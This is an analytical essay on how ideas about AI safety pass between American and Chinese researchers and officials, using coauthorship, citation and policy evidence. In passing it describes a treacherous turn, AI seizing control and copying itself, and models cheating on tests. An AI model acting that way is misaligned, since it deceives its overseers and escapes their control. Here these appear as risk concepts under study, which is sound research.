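A percentage like WIRED's depends heavily on the denominator. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of who writes research on bias in AI, found 13 joint US-China papers. They make up 3% of the 389 papers with American authors but 22% of the 60 with Chinese authors. German researchers also had 60 papers, 14 of them with Americans, so in this field Chinese researchers worked with Americans about as often as German researchers did. British researchers did so more often, on 29 of their 79 papers.

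Whether 141 joint papers is a lot also depends on how many we would expect. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, tried to account for this across almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. In their example from 2021, Italy wrote 198 papers with France and Tunisia wrote 52, but those papers made up 5% of Italy's joint papers and 15% of Tunisia's. Tunisia's tie with France was therefore closer relative to the number of joint papers it wrote.

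To correct for size, they generated 500 random versions of the world's network of joint papers for each year. In these versions each country kept, on average, its total number of joint papers and its number of partner countries, but the links between countries were otherwise random. They then scored each real pair of countries:

z = (actual joint papers − average in the random versions) ÷ standard deviation in the random versions

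A score above 2 marks an unusually strong tie. In 2017–2021, the United States had such ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but they had none with each other. The score for the pair has fallen since 2000, although no other pair has written more joint AI papers since 2008 and the number kept rising. Two countries that publish so much would write far more papers together if they chose partners at random.

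So China can be the largest foreign partner of American safety researchers and still write fewer papers with them than its size would predict. Politics may explain some of the gap, but so may distance, which the random networks don't account for. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, estimated that across all science, doubling the distance between two cities in different countries reduced the expected number of joint papers by about 23% in 2000 and 28% in 2022. It reduced citations by at most a little over 1%. Coauthors still seem to need to meet in person, which isn't necessary for citing a paper.

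Governments can also disrupt joint work more easily than citation. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) relayed a Japanese government finding that joint US-China papers in all fields fell by 5% in 2021, while international papers in general rose by 7%. In March 2026 NeurIPS announced that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under American sanctions, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). NeurIPS reportedly reversed the decision soon afterwards. If the rule had stayed, researchers at those institutions could still have read and cited every paper at the conference.

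Joint papers may matter more than you would expect from their number. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, by AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, found that joint AI papers had more impact than work the two countries did separately. Some of that difference could be due to selection, since well-known researchers find foreign partners more easily.

All these counts go by institution, so they miss a large amount of contact. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes researchers from China as among the largest contributors to leading AI research at American companies and universities. If one of them reads a Zhihu thread about alignment and mentions it to colleagues in California, the idea has passed directly from China to the United States, but no count of joint papers would include it.

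### How many safety papers does each country write?

Citations also depend on how much work there is to cite. ETO, part of Georgetown's CSET, has published two estimates of the number of AI safety papers by country, in *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*.

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | About 30,000 | About 45,000 |
| With American authors | 40% | 30% |
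| With Chinese authors | 12% | 12% |
| With European authors | 19% | 18% |
| Most-cited tenth, American authors | 58% | 44% |
| Most-cited tenth, Chinese authors | 20% | 18% |
| Most-cited tenth, European authors | 15% | 17% |

The drop in the American share is probably not real. The two periods overlap in five of their six years. The total rose by 15,000 between the editions, but the number of papers with American authors rose only from about 12,000 to 13,500. For both editions to be right, Americans would have to have written only around one in seven of the safety papers from 2023. More likely, ETO's underlying data changed, and ETO calls its numbers fuzzy estimates. The order of the countries is safer to use than the exact shares.

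ETO also defines safety much more broadly than alignment, including security and related concerns. A machine-learning model selects the articles and sometimes includes ones that don't fit the definition. Prominent groups of papers in the first edition dealt with data poisoning, gender bias and explaining a model's decisions. A researcher who works on loss of control would consider many of the 45,000 articles outside their field.

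More important for the exchange of ideas, ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese. It counts a Beijing laboratory's paper in English but not an essay in a Chinese philosophy journal with no English abstract. Its figure for the Chinese share is therefore too low, by an unknown amount. Americans would need a translator to read the missing articles, so omitting them makes Chinese safety research look more directly accessible than it is.

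This gap may partly explain why China accounts for a smaller share of ETO's safety papers than of AI publications overall. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts China's share of the world's AI publications at nearly 36% by 2025, three times its share of ETO's safety papers. That ratio is rough because the two figures come from different years and methods, but ETO's own English-language data also show that Chinese authors were less common in safety than in AI generally.

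### Who cites whom?

The most direct evidence on citations in machine learning is a few years old. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) labelled the NeurIPS papers from 2012 to 2021 by the region of their authors' institutions and counted which regions' work each paper cited.

American papers made up 60% of the sample but received 34% of the citations in Chinese papers. Chinese papers made up 34% of the sample and received 9% of the citations in American papers. Both groups cited each other less than their shares of the sample would suggest, but the shortfall was much greater on the American side. Chinese papers cited American work more than Chinese work, which received 21% of their citations. Part of the gap exists because papers cite older work, and there was less Chinese research in earlier years.

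The sample is a small and unrepresentative part of the conference. From 9,460 papers, Zhao and colleagues dropped 43% because a Chinese database had no record of the authors. They then dropped papers from large corporate laboratories such as Google's and Tencent's, which rarely state which office an author works in, and papers with authors in more than one region. That left 1,792 papers. Excluding the corporate laboratories matters most for alignment, because companies do so much of the work.

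The same paper has a good example of how citations don't carry ethical arguments about data. Duke University withdrew a set of video recordings for tracking people across cameras because the researchers had not obtained the consent of the students they filmed. Researchers in China kept using the recordings. Apparently the ethical argument either didn't reach them or didn't persuade them. Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody can know which, because the Americans never discussed it with them.

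Some Chinese work gets little attention abroad despite being well known in China. "Deep forests", an alternative to neural networks, came from Nanjing University, where Zhihua Zhou had warned against building strong AI. By 2022 it had over 600 citations, most of them Chinese. It was available in English, so a lack of translation doesn't explain its limited reach abroad.

Much of the discussion of Chinese citations is about the suspicion that Chinese scientists mainly cite one another. Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, quote a Japanese finding that 62% of citations to China's most-cited papers come from within China, compared with 24% for the United States. They ask how much of the Chinese share is simply due to how much China publishes.

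Using a method similar to that of Gallo and colleagues, they randomly shuffled the citations among more than 44 million papers from all sciences, keeping each paper's number of references, the number of times others cited it, and the years involved. The home bias is the real share of domestic references divided by the share in the shuffled version. In an invented example, if 30% of a country's references would go to its own papers by chance and 45% actually do, the ratio is 1.5. If those figures are 40% and 52% ten years later, domestic citation has risen but the ratio has fallen to 1.3.

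Scientists in China cite more Chinese work than they used to, yet the ratio has fallen for about fifteen years. It is still above 1, as it is for the other four large countries in the study, and is generally no higher than theirs. This is decent evidence against the idea that Chinese science has closed itself off. However, Deng and colleagues assign each paper to the country of its first author, and they don't adjust for subject, although scientists in China have good reason to cite one another in any field China leads.

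Wu and colleagues looked at the direction of citations between countries, using 39 million articles from 2000 to 2022. They found that Chinese papers cite American ones far more than the reverse, with each country also favouring its own. They express this as a "preference", which has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. Their model predicts the number of citations from papers in one city to papers in another:

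expected citations = α × f(t) × n₁ × n₂ × θ₂ × C ÷ d^β

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of papers in the citing and cited cities, d is the distance between them, and β is how strongly distance matters. The term f(t) adjusts for the age of the cited work, since papers get most of their citations at certain ages. θ₂ is how much the cited city attracts citations in general, whether through good research or a famous university, and α sets the overall level. C is the preference, which depends only on the two countries and includes whatever the other terms don't explain.

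For each citing country, the geometric average of C across all the countries it could cite is 1. A high value means that a country cites another more than its own norm, after allowing for size, distance, age and pull. When Wu and colleagues write that the United States shows almost no tendency to cite Chinese research, they mean that C adds almost nothing to the prediction, though Americans still cite a great many Chinese papers.

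C doesn't measure prejudice either, and it may partly reflect quality. If the model halved every country's preference for citing China and doubled the pull of every Chinese city, it would predict the same citations to China. The data fit both descriptions equally well, so the split between preference and pull depends on the assumptions Wu and colleagues made about likely values. Some of the apparent worldwide preference for American papers could therefore be a judgement that they are more useful. The imbalance between the two countries is easier to believe because the raw NeurIPS figures show one in the same direction.

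Gallo and colleagues add citations both ways into a single figure for each pair of countries, so they can't confirm the direction of citation. They find that total citations and joint papers between China and the United States have both grown more slowly than expected by chance.

### A survey from Peking University

None of these databases separates alignment from the rest of AI, but individual papers show how ideas about alignment pass between English and Chinese. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, by Jiaming Ji, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, came out in English as a preprint in October 2023 and later in *ACM Computing Surveys*. The team, most of whom worked at Peking University, included Yaodong Yang, who lectures on alignment to Chinese students, and Gao Wen, who had co-written the 2021 article on the risks of AGI.

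A few of its best-known references show the pattern, though they are too few to give percentages.

- **American and British companies, research papers:** the 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind on training AI from people's preferences between pairs of examples.
- **Safety researchers mainly in the United States, preprints:** the 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on systems that learn goals of their own during training.
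- **An American university, a book:** Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*.
- **Peking University, research papers in English:** BeaverTails, a collection of answers from language models that people had labelled as helpful or harmful.

The Beijing team didn't need Chinese translations of the technical ideas in the first two groups. It read them in English, built on them in work such as BeaverTails, and published the results in English, so an American could cite BeaverTails without knowing Chinese. Russell's book, however, does have a Chinese translation, and a citation doesn't show which edition someone read.

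The survey is also a joint paper. Its authors list Peking University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Southern California as affiliations. They also include Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, who usually work as intermediaries but here helped to write the clearest example of direct contact. The survey is itself an intermediary for students who read it instead of the hundreds of works it cites.

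### Why one percentage won't do

If we compared these figures with the million or more views of Chinese media reports on *AI 2027*, the share of the exchange that counted as direct would depend almost entirely on the unit we chose.

The share that passes directly depends on whether we count items or people. Suppose 12 Chinese papers, with 60 authors among them, cite an essay, and one joint paper by five people tests its main claim. A WeChat account also summarises the essay for 100,000 viewers, and 40 people discuss it at a closed meeting. The citing papers and the joint paper make up 13 of the 15 papers, posts and meetings, or 87%, but their authors are only 65 of the 100,105 people involved, or less than 0.1%.

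These counts can't be usefully converted to a common unit, because a view may last two seconds while a joint paper may take five people a year. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) argues that joint papers are better than citations for studying how separate two research communities are, because co-authors engage fully with each other's work and a citation is a noisy sign of interest. A researcher may cite a paper to attack it, or because a reviewer asked.

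The measures also differ in timing. As *The Securitization of Science* (2026) notes, joint papers appear only after a publication lag, so those in this year's database reflect decisions made a year or two ago. WeChat views arrive within days. A comparison over the month after an essay appears would show almost only media, while one over five years would show more citations and fewer surviving posts.

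Much of this exchange leaves no record. A Chinese engineer who reads an English paper and changes a training method may never publish anything. Direct reading is probably the most undercounted route, because readers, unlike intermediaries, don't have to produce anything visible.

### How to trace an idea

A better study would start with the ideas and trace where people got them. Researchers could choose 20 ideas that began in English, find the earliest Chinese texts that use each one, and record the source each text gives. They could do the same in reverse for ideas that began in Chinese.

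Choosing the ideas is the step most likely to spoil the result. A researcher who picks famous examples will pick ideas that spread, perhaps through the media. It would be fairer to draw ideas at random from a list made for another purpose, such as the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report*, and keep those that never appear in Chinese. For the reverse direction, the list must come from Chinese journals and reports, because a list taken from *ChinAI* would contain only ideas that an intermediary had already brought into English.

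The ideas also need a known starting date and distinctive wording. Superalignment would work well, because OpenAI announced it in July 2023 and 超级对齐 is easy to search for. Loss of control would be unsuitable, since 失控 is an everyday word that people in China were using about machines long before anyone translated essays on AI risk. The searches should include the English terms too, because Chinese specialists often leave them untranslated.

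For each idea, the researcher would collect the first ten research papers and the first ten texts for general readers, and keep the two groups apart. With 20 ideas that makes up to 400 texts. Stopping at the very first text would be simpler, but it may be a post that nobody read, or the earliest one that a platform hasn't deleted. Two people would then independently give each text one of these codes:

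| Code | What the text cites or credits |
|---|---|
| Original | The foreign paper, book or essay itself |
| Translation | A full translation |
| Summary | A news report, newsletter or video about the original |
| Person | A lecture, meeting or conversation |
| Domestic research | A paper or survey from the reader's own country |
| None | No source |

The coders would record every source a text names. Their agreement is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If they agree on 85% of texts and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 0.75, which is good enough to use. At 15 minutes a text, the coding would take each coder about 100 hours.

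Texts that cite no source should stay in the count, which makes the result a range. Suppose that of 200 general articles, 60 cite the original, 80 cite a translation or summary and 60 cite nothing. If the citations are honest, between 30% and 60% of the articles came straight from the original, depending on how many of the 60 without citations did.

Not all citations of English work will be direct, since a writer can take an argument from AI Era and link to the English essay. Mistakes shared with Chinese coverage can reveal this, such as the wrong page count that spread through coverage of *AI 2027*, an odd translation of a term, or a missing section. But if an idea appears in a Chinese research paper before any Chinese translation or summary exists, the author can't have got it from one.

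The researcher could also contact the writers of one text in five and ask how they first heard of the idea. Memories are unreliable, and some people would rather say they had read the paper than seen a video about it. But the answers would show roughly how often people who cite the original first heard of the idea through an intermediary, and the researcher could widen the ranges accordingly.

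## Do the translated ideas influence Chinese researchers and officials?

Western writing on AI risk has influenced several prominent Chinese researchers and, through them, some of the official language about keeping AI under control. There is much less evidence that it has influenced binding rules. Translation explains only part of this influence, because the researchers closest to officials read English, and a few of them helped write the foreign texts.

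### Meeting an idea, holding it and acting on it

The claim that Western ideas have "influenced" Chinese scientists may mean that the scientists know of the ideas, agree with them or act on them, and each of these needs different evidence.

| Claim | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| They have met the idea | A citation, or a distinctive term or example from the original | Views of an article about it |
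| They hold the idea | Years of saying so to Chinese audiences, especially at some cost | One signature on an international statement |
| They act on the idea | Money, staff, safety tests, binding rules or a delayed release | A speech, or a framework that nobody has to follow |

Someone could meet all three standards without getting the idea from a foreign source. To show influence, we also need a reason to think that the person would have thought or acted differently without that source.

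Experts' public statements in China are also an imperfect guide to their beliefs. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, experts rarely contradict the Party, and some repeat messages that officials want them to promote. But they have considerable freedom where the leadership has no settled view, so their statements on those subjects are some evidence of what they believe. Others may discuss AI risk mainly to join a supposed global class of farsighted technologists, though this motive is more plausible for people who took up the subject recently than for those who have written about it for ten years.

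### What Huang and Gao took from Bostrom

The best-documented case is *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen published with five colleagues at Peking University. The article came out of a strategy project funded by the Chinese Academy of Engineering and appeared in the academy's journal, so its intended readers probably included policy advisers.

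Much of the second half follows Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* closely. Liu and colleagues describe the "treacherous turn", in which an AI obeys people while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get away with it. They also go through Bostrom's four ways of giving a machine safe motives:

- writing rules or goals for it directly
- limiting its ambitions
- starting with a system whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent
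- giving it a procedure for working out the right standards by itself

The examples even include an AI that is told to make people smile and does it by stimulating their muscles. Nobody is likely to have come up with this whole set independently, so it almost certainly draws on Bostrom's ideas.

They draw less on two other Western works. From Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* they take the image of human abilities as a landscape that computers are slowly flooding. They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others on accidents in machine learning, only to show that foreigners were studying the subject. They may have known the paper partly through other people's accounts, since they attribute it to OpenAI although Google researchers led the work.

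*Technical Countermeasures* cites the English originals of all three. It lists Oxford University Press as the publisher of *Superintelligence* and Penguin Random House as the publisher of *Life 3.0*. The English version of the reference list marks Chinese-language works as "Chinese", and neither book has that label. Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* has it even though its listed publisher is American, which could be a mistake or a sign that somebody used a translation. The list also dates *Superintelligence* to 2015, a year after the first edition.

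This is decent evidence of direct reading but not proof, since people sometimes read a translation and cite the original. A better test would be to compare the article's Chinese terms for "treacherous turn" and "domesticity" (Bostrom's word for limiting an AI's ambitions) with those in the book's published translations. Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI later helped translate the article into English, which brought some of Bostrom's arguments back into their original language.

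The writers may not have fully absorbed the ideas. They call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way of giving AI human values, then say in the next paragraph that reproducing those values would be extremely difficult and possible only by emulating a whole brain. They also say that Chinese academics and companies cared more about developing AI than about the security of AGI, which suggests the writers saw themselves as exceptions. The journal's page shows 5,784 visits and no citations, though its citation counter probably misses some.

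In a January 2015 newspaper essay, which the article cites, Huang argued that a machine could match or surpass the human brain. He hoped that such a "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that it might turn out to be a devil instead of an angel. Six years later he was the sixth of seven authors on the article, which concluded that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe. This is roughly what we would expect if Bostrom had changed Huang's mind, but Huang may not have written that passage.

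In 2023 Huang signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, good evidence that he took the danger seriously. But by 2025 he was saying the right response was to build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear. The Beijing Academy of AI, which he chairs, has produced little safety research.

Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has one of the largest groups of safety researchers in China. He argues that safety should improve as fast as capability, so that a graph of one against the other would be a line at 45 degrees. He introduced the idea soon after METR, an American group that tests AI models, published a similar graph of dangerous capabilities and protective measures. The timing suggests that he borrowed it. Zhou worked for IBM in the United States for more than a decade, so he probably didn't need a translation to read METR's work.

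### How foreign debates reach Chinese regulators

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes a four-layer "policy funnel" through which ideas end up in Chinese regulations. First, a new technology or a scandal creates a problem. Second, Xi Jinping's priorities and Party ideology shape how officials see it. Third, academics, journalists, think tanks and companies argue about solutions in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas". Finally, ministries and Party bodies write the rules. In practice, proposals move back and forth between the layers. Up to 2023, Xi seemed to have set the direction of AI policy without managing the details.

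Foreign ideas mostly enter China through academics, journalists and companies. The clearest case is deepfakes, as *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) shows. The first Chinese state-media article on deepfakes, in August 2018, described an American military research project for detecting fake videos. Almost all the early articles cited American research, and one used an explainer from Carnegie, which published Sheehan's paper. In February 2019, a user called Face Change Bro caused a public argument by putting one actress's face on another's body in a clip from an old television series. Within two months, legislators proposed an amendment against faking people's likenesses.

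Tencent then changed the vocabulary. In May 2020 its research institute published a report that reviewed American and European proposals and argued that "deepfake" unfairly stigmatised a useful technology. It suggested "deep synthesis" (深度合成) instead, a term that had never appeared in Chinese state media. In January 2022 the internet regulator used the new term in the title of its draft rules. The regulator defined the term broadly enough to cover AI-written text, so Tencent may have helped bring more of its own products under regulation.

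The rules on recommendation algorithms were linked to American scholarship through more steps. Chinese sociologists who studied food-delivery workers drew on American scholars such as Nick Seaver, who had written about algorithms as a form of culture. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* used the sociologists' research in an article about couriers who ran red lights to meet the apps' deadlines. The article caused an outcry, and advisers who had worked on the rules told Sheehan it was the reason the regulator added protections for workers. But Seaver's concept played little part by then, since readers were angry about the couriers' deaths.

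A foreign source can also look more important than it was. While experts were advising on the same rules, one of them mentioned New York City's new directory of the algorithms its agencies used. China then created a registry of algorithms with rather similar public entries. But a Chinese legal scholar, Liu Deliang, had called for a registry in 2016, and Chinese governments had long kept registers of everything from building projects to the colours of cars. China's registry also covers companies rather than public agencies.

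These cases show how an argument about alignment could reach a regulator, though none of them is about alignment. More than a hundred outside experts may advise on a single regulation, and some draft parts of it. Any of them who has read Stuart Russell can raise his arguments while advising. However, public anger also helped bring about the rules on deepfakes and delivery workers. Loss of control over AI doesn't yet affect ordinary people the way delivery deadlines affect couriers, so experts probably have to persuade officials without public pressure.

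### The China AI Safety and Development Association

A small group of experts created a national body concerned with catastrophic risks. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and Party documents. The main figures were Andrew Yao, the governance scholar Xue Lan and the former diplomat Fu Ying, all at Tsinghua University, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

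The idea of a safety institute came from abroad. Britain and the United States announced the first two during the British summit in November 2023, with Chinese delegates present. In June 2024 Tegmark raised the subject at a conference in Beijing, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about having a Chinese institute. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role, and websites appeared that purported to represent a Chinese institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI summit.

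The Chinese association's founders set it up mainly to represent China abroad, whereas the British institute tests models and began with £50 million a year and over a hundred staff. As of mid-2025, the association seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. It brings together existing organisations, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI and bodies under the industry ministry, which spared the government from having to choose among them.

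At the launch the association handed out a statement in English and Chinese. The English version calls on scientists and governments to set "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warnings (预警) about such systems. The English version, read mainly by foreigners, is more demanding because a threshold is a level fixed in advance.

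Singer and colleagues consider the association a victory for people who had long warned about catastrophic risks. They see it as evidence that ideas about safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. But they also think the government supported it largely because it wanted a place in international discussions. If so, the founders believe these ideas and have acted on them, while the government acted mainly for a different reason.

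At about the same time, Chinese companies also adopted a form of pledge that clearly came from abroad, whatever they understood by 安全 ("safety" or "security"). In May 2024 developers at a summit in Seoul, including the Chinese company Zhipu, promised to set thresholds for severe risks. That December, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic version, which an industry alliance organised under the industry ministry's guidance.

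### Loss of control in official texts

Official Chinese texts have become more specific about control since 2021.

| Date | Text | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms from a science ministry committee | AI should always be under human control |
| July 2024 | Decision of the Party's Third Plenum | A plan to set up a system for supervising AI safety |
| September 2024 | *AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0* | AI may obtain outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from people |
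| April 2025 | Official account of a Politburo study session | "Unprecedented risks"; plans for monitoring, warning and emergency response |
| September 2025 | *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* | Similar warnings, plus sudden gains in capability and threats to human survival |

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published version 3.0 of the framework in September 2026, between Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai and the warning in *Qiushi*.

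These texts rarely name their sources, so any foreign influence has to be found in the wording or the people involved. Xi said in 2018 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable (可控), but the word "controllable" is almost no evidence of foreign influence, because Chinese officials had already used similar language about foreign technology. Think-tank papers are sometimes more open about their sources. The white paper in DigiChina's *Translation: Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019) introduces its subject with Asimov, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

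The list of dangers in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* is better evidence. It includes an AI that gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power, which is a standard Western picture of loss of control. The scientists who met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety had put copying and power-seeking among their red lines six months earlier. But the framework also warns that AI may become self-aware, which English-language safety researchers usually treat as a separate question. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, had made uncontrollable consciousness one of their three main sources of risk. The framework seems to combine a foreign list with a concern already common in China.

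Xue Lan chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms, and he, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang later helped to write *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). The paper, published in *Science*, warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Tsinghua's school of public policy then published the full text in Chinese. So some of China's most influential advisers had co-written the original, and the translation was for other readers.

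Officials have done less than this language might suggest. In late 2025, *AI Safety in China #23* reported that China's revised Cybersecurity Law had a new clause on AI but no new legal requirements. New guidelines for responding to AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly. The more detailed standard for chatbots lists 31 risks but not loss of control. The framework explicitly addresses loss of control, but the rules that companies must satisfy before a release do not, so the host of The Cognitive Revolution was only partly right to say that China's national safety standards explicitly address it.

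*What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) describes the same gap internationally. In Dong's account, scientists and policymakers from many countries nodded gravely at Geoffrey Hinton's speech in Shanghai, as they do at conference after conference, but they agree on little about what to do next.

### The sceptical case

The Chinese insider who complained on LessWrong that the country's safety forums merely repeat Western ideas also argued that the government was regulating AI because it saw the technology as a threat to stability at home. The author thought it was naive to see China's draft rules on generative AI as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to limit AI, as some Western readers had in 2023. The author compared this to nuclear policy, where a country that regulates its power stations isn't offering to give up its weapons.

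The author also doubted that scientists would pass the message on to China's leaders. Weird ideas are riskier for people in China, the author argued, and a scientist would have to tell a friend in the Politburo that some Americans wanted limits on AI while the US government was trying to cripple China's. The author had found only one Chinese group doing technical work on alignment, and its founder was paying for everything personally.

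Several replies challenged this. One reader pointed out that the post contained almost no evidence, such as quotations from Chinese newspapers. Another said that their recent interview about AI safety with a Chinese magazine had drawn more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. A reader who had done business in China thought that its leaders, many of them engineers, might be more open to technical arguments about safety than Western politicians are.

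The best reply was that the author was right about Beijing's motives but that this didn't matter. If the government considers powerful AI a threat to stability, an American model is a threat too, so Beijing has a reason to want limits on both countries. It could then act as safety advocates hope without sharing their ideas.

In the comments, the author added that AI safety isn't a weird idea in China, and that people talk about it, think about it briefly and mostly forget it. The author's colleagues found it interesting and said they might change jobs if a company paid them well to work on it. Some of them partly believed the idea, but nobody was paying them to act on it. These are only personal impressions, but they plausibly describe many offices, probably including some outside China.

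The gloomier parts of the post are now out of date. Yao, who has warned that AI could eliminate humanity, received a public letter of praise from Xi in 2024. Zheng Nanning gave his public warning in Shanghai only three months after briefing the Politburo, though it is unknown whether he told the Politburo the same thing. Such warnings no longer seem to damage a career. The post's other point still stands, since domestic rules don't show that a government wants a treaty.

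### Other explanations

Independent Chinese thought explains some of the interest in AI risk. Zhao Tingyang's essay on superintelligence, which Ding translated, offered a remedy from ancient Chinese political philosophy. Wang Yanyu's *人工智能风险研究* ("AI Risk Research", 2020), a paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, uses the term 致毁知识, roughly "knowledge that leads to destruction", and argues that ethical rules and corporate self-regulation could not contain the dangers of strong AI. Weng Chunlu's *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Second-Order Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance", 2025), written from the Central Party School, discusses an AI "Chernobyl" and bases its argument on "bottom-line thinking", the Party's phrase for preparing for the worst.

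These writers' work shows that Chinese traditions can support serious concern about AI, but not that the writers were cut off from foreign ideas. Even Huang's early essay ends with a quotation from Alan Turing, translated into classical Chinese. Zeng's *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* argues for moving from preventing risk to living in symbiosis with AI, which is quite unlike most Western proposals, but it starts from Turing and cites the textbook Russell co-wrote.

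Direct reading of English work explains more of the influence on researchers than translation does. This fits the references in the 2021 article, Zhou's graph, Yang's comparison of Western proposals and the Tsinghua professors' part in the *Science* paper. Translation probably mattered more to people outside the field, and some of the translated work was fiction. In 2015 the historian of science Jiang Xiaoyuan, who had just co-translated a collection of science fiction from the journal *Nature*, warned that people might lose control (失控) of strong AI and would lose it completely once superintelligence arrived.

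The third explanation is experience with models, since anyone who trains a model that cheats on its tests can see the problem without reading Bostrom. Slides by Concordia AI show that Chinese safety tests have begun to cover power-seeking and assistance with chemical or biological weapons, in addition to offensive content. Singer and colleagues write that Chinese leaders may worry more about a dangerous model from a Chinese company than about an American one that most Chinese citizens can't use.

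Dates help to separate these explanations. The article by Liu and colleagues and the ethical norms appeared in 2021, as did CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which advised caution over AGI research. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so experience with modern chatbots can't account for any of them. After that, Chinese models improved rapidly while Chinese scientists attended more foreign meetings, so dates are little help with later documents.

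It is also hard to separate what researchers learn from their own experiments from what they learn by reading, because they mostly find the dangers they test for. *AI Safety in China #23* mentions Chinese work on measuring the risk that AI agents will copy themselves. These Chinese results may alarm officials more than any translated book could, but Western researchers had been testing for self-replication for years. If a Chinese laboratory reported a kind of failure that nobody abroad had thought to look for, that would be stronger evidence of independent experience.
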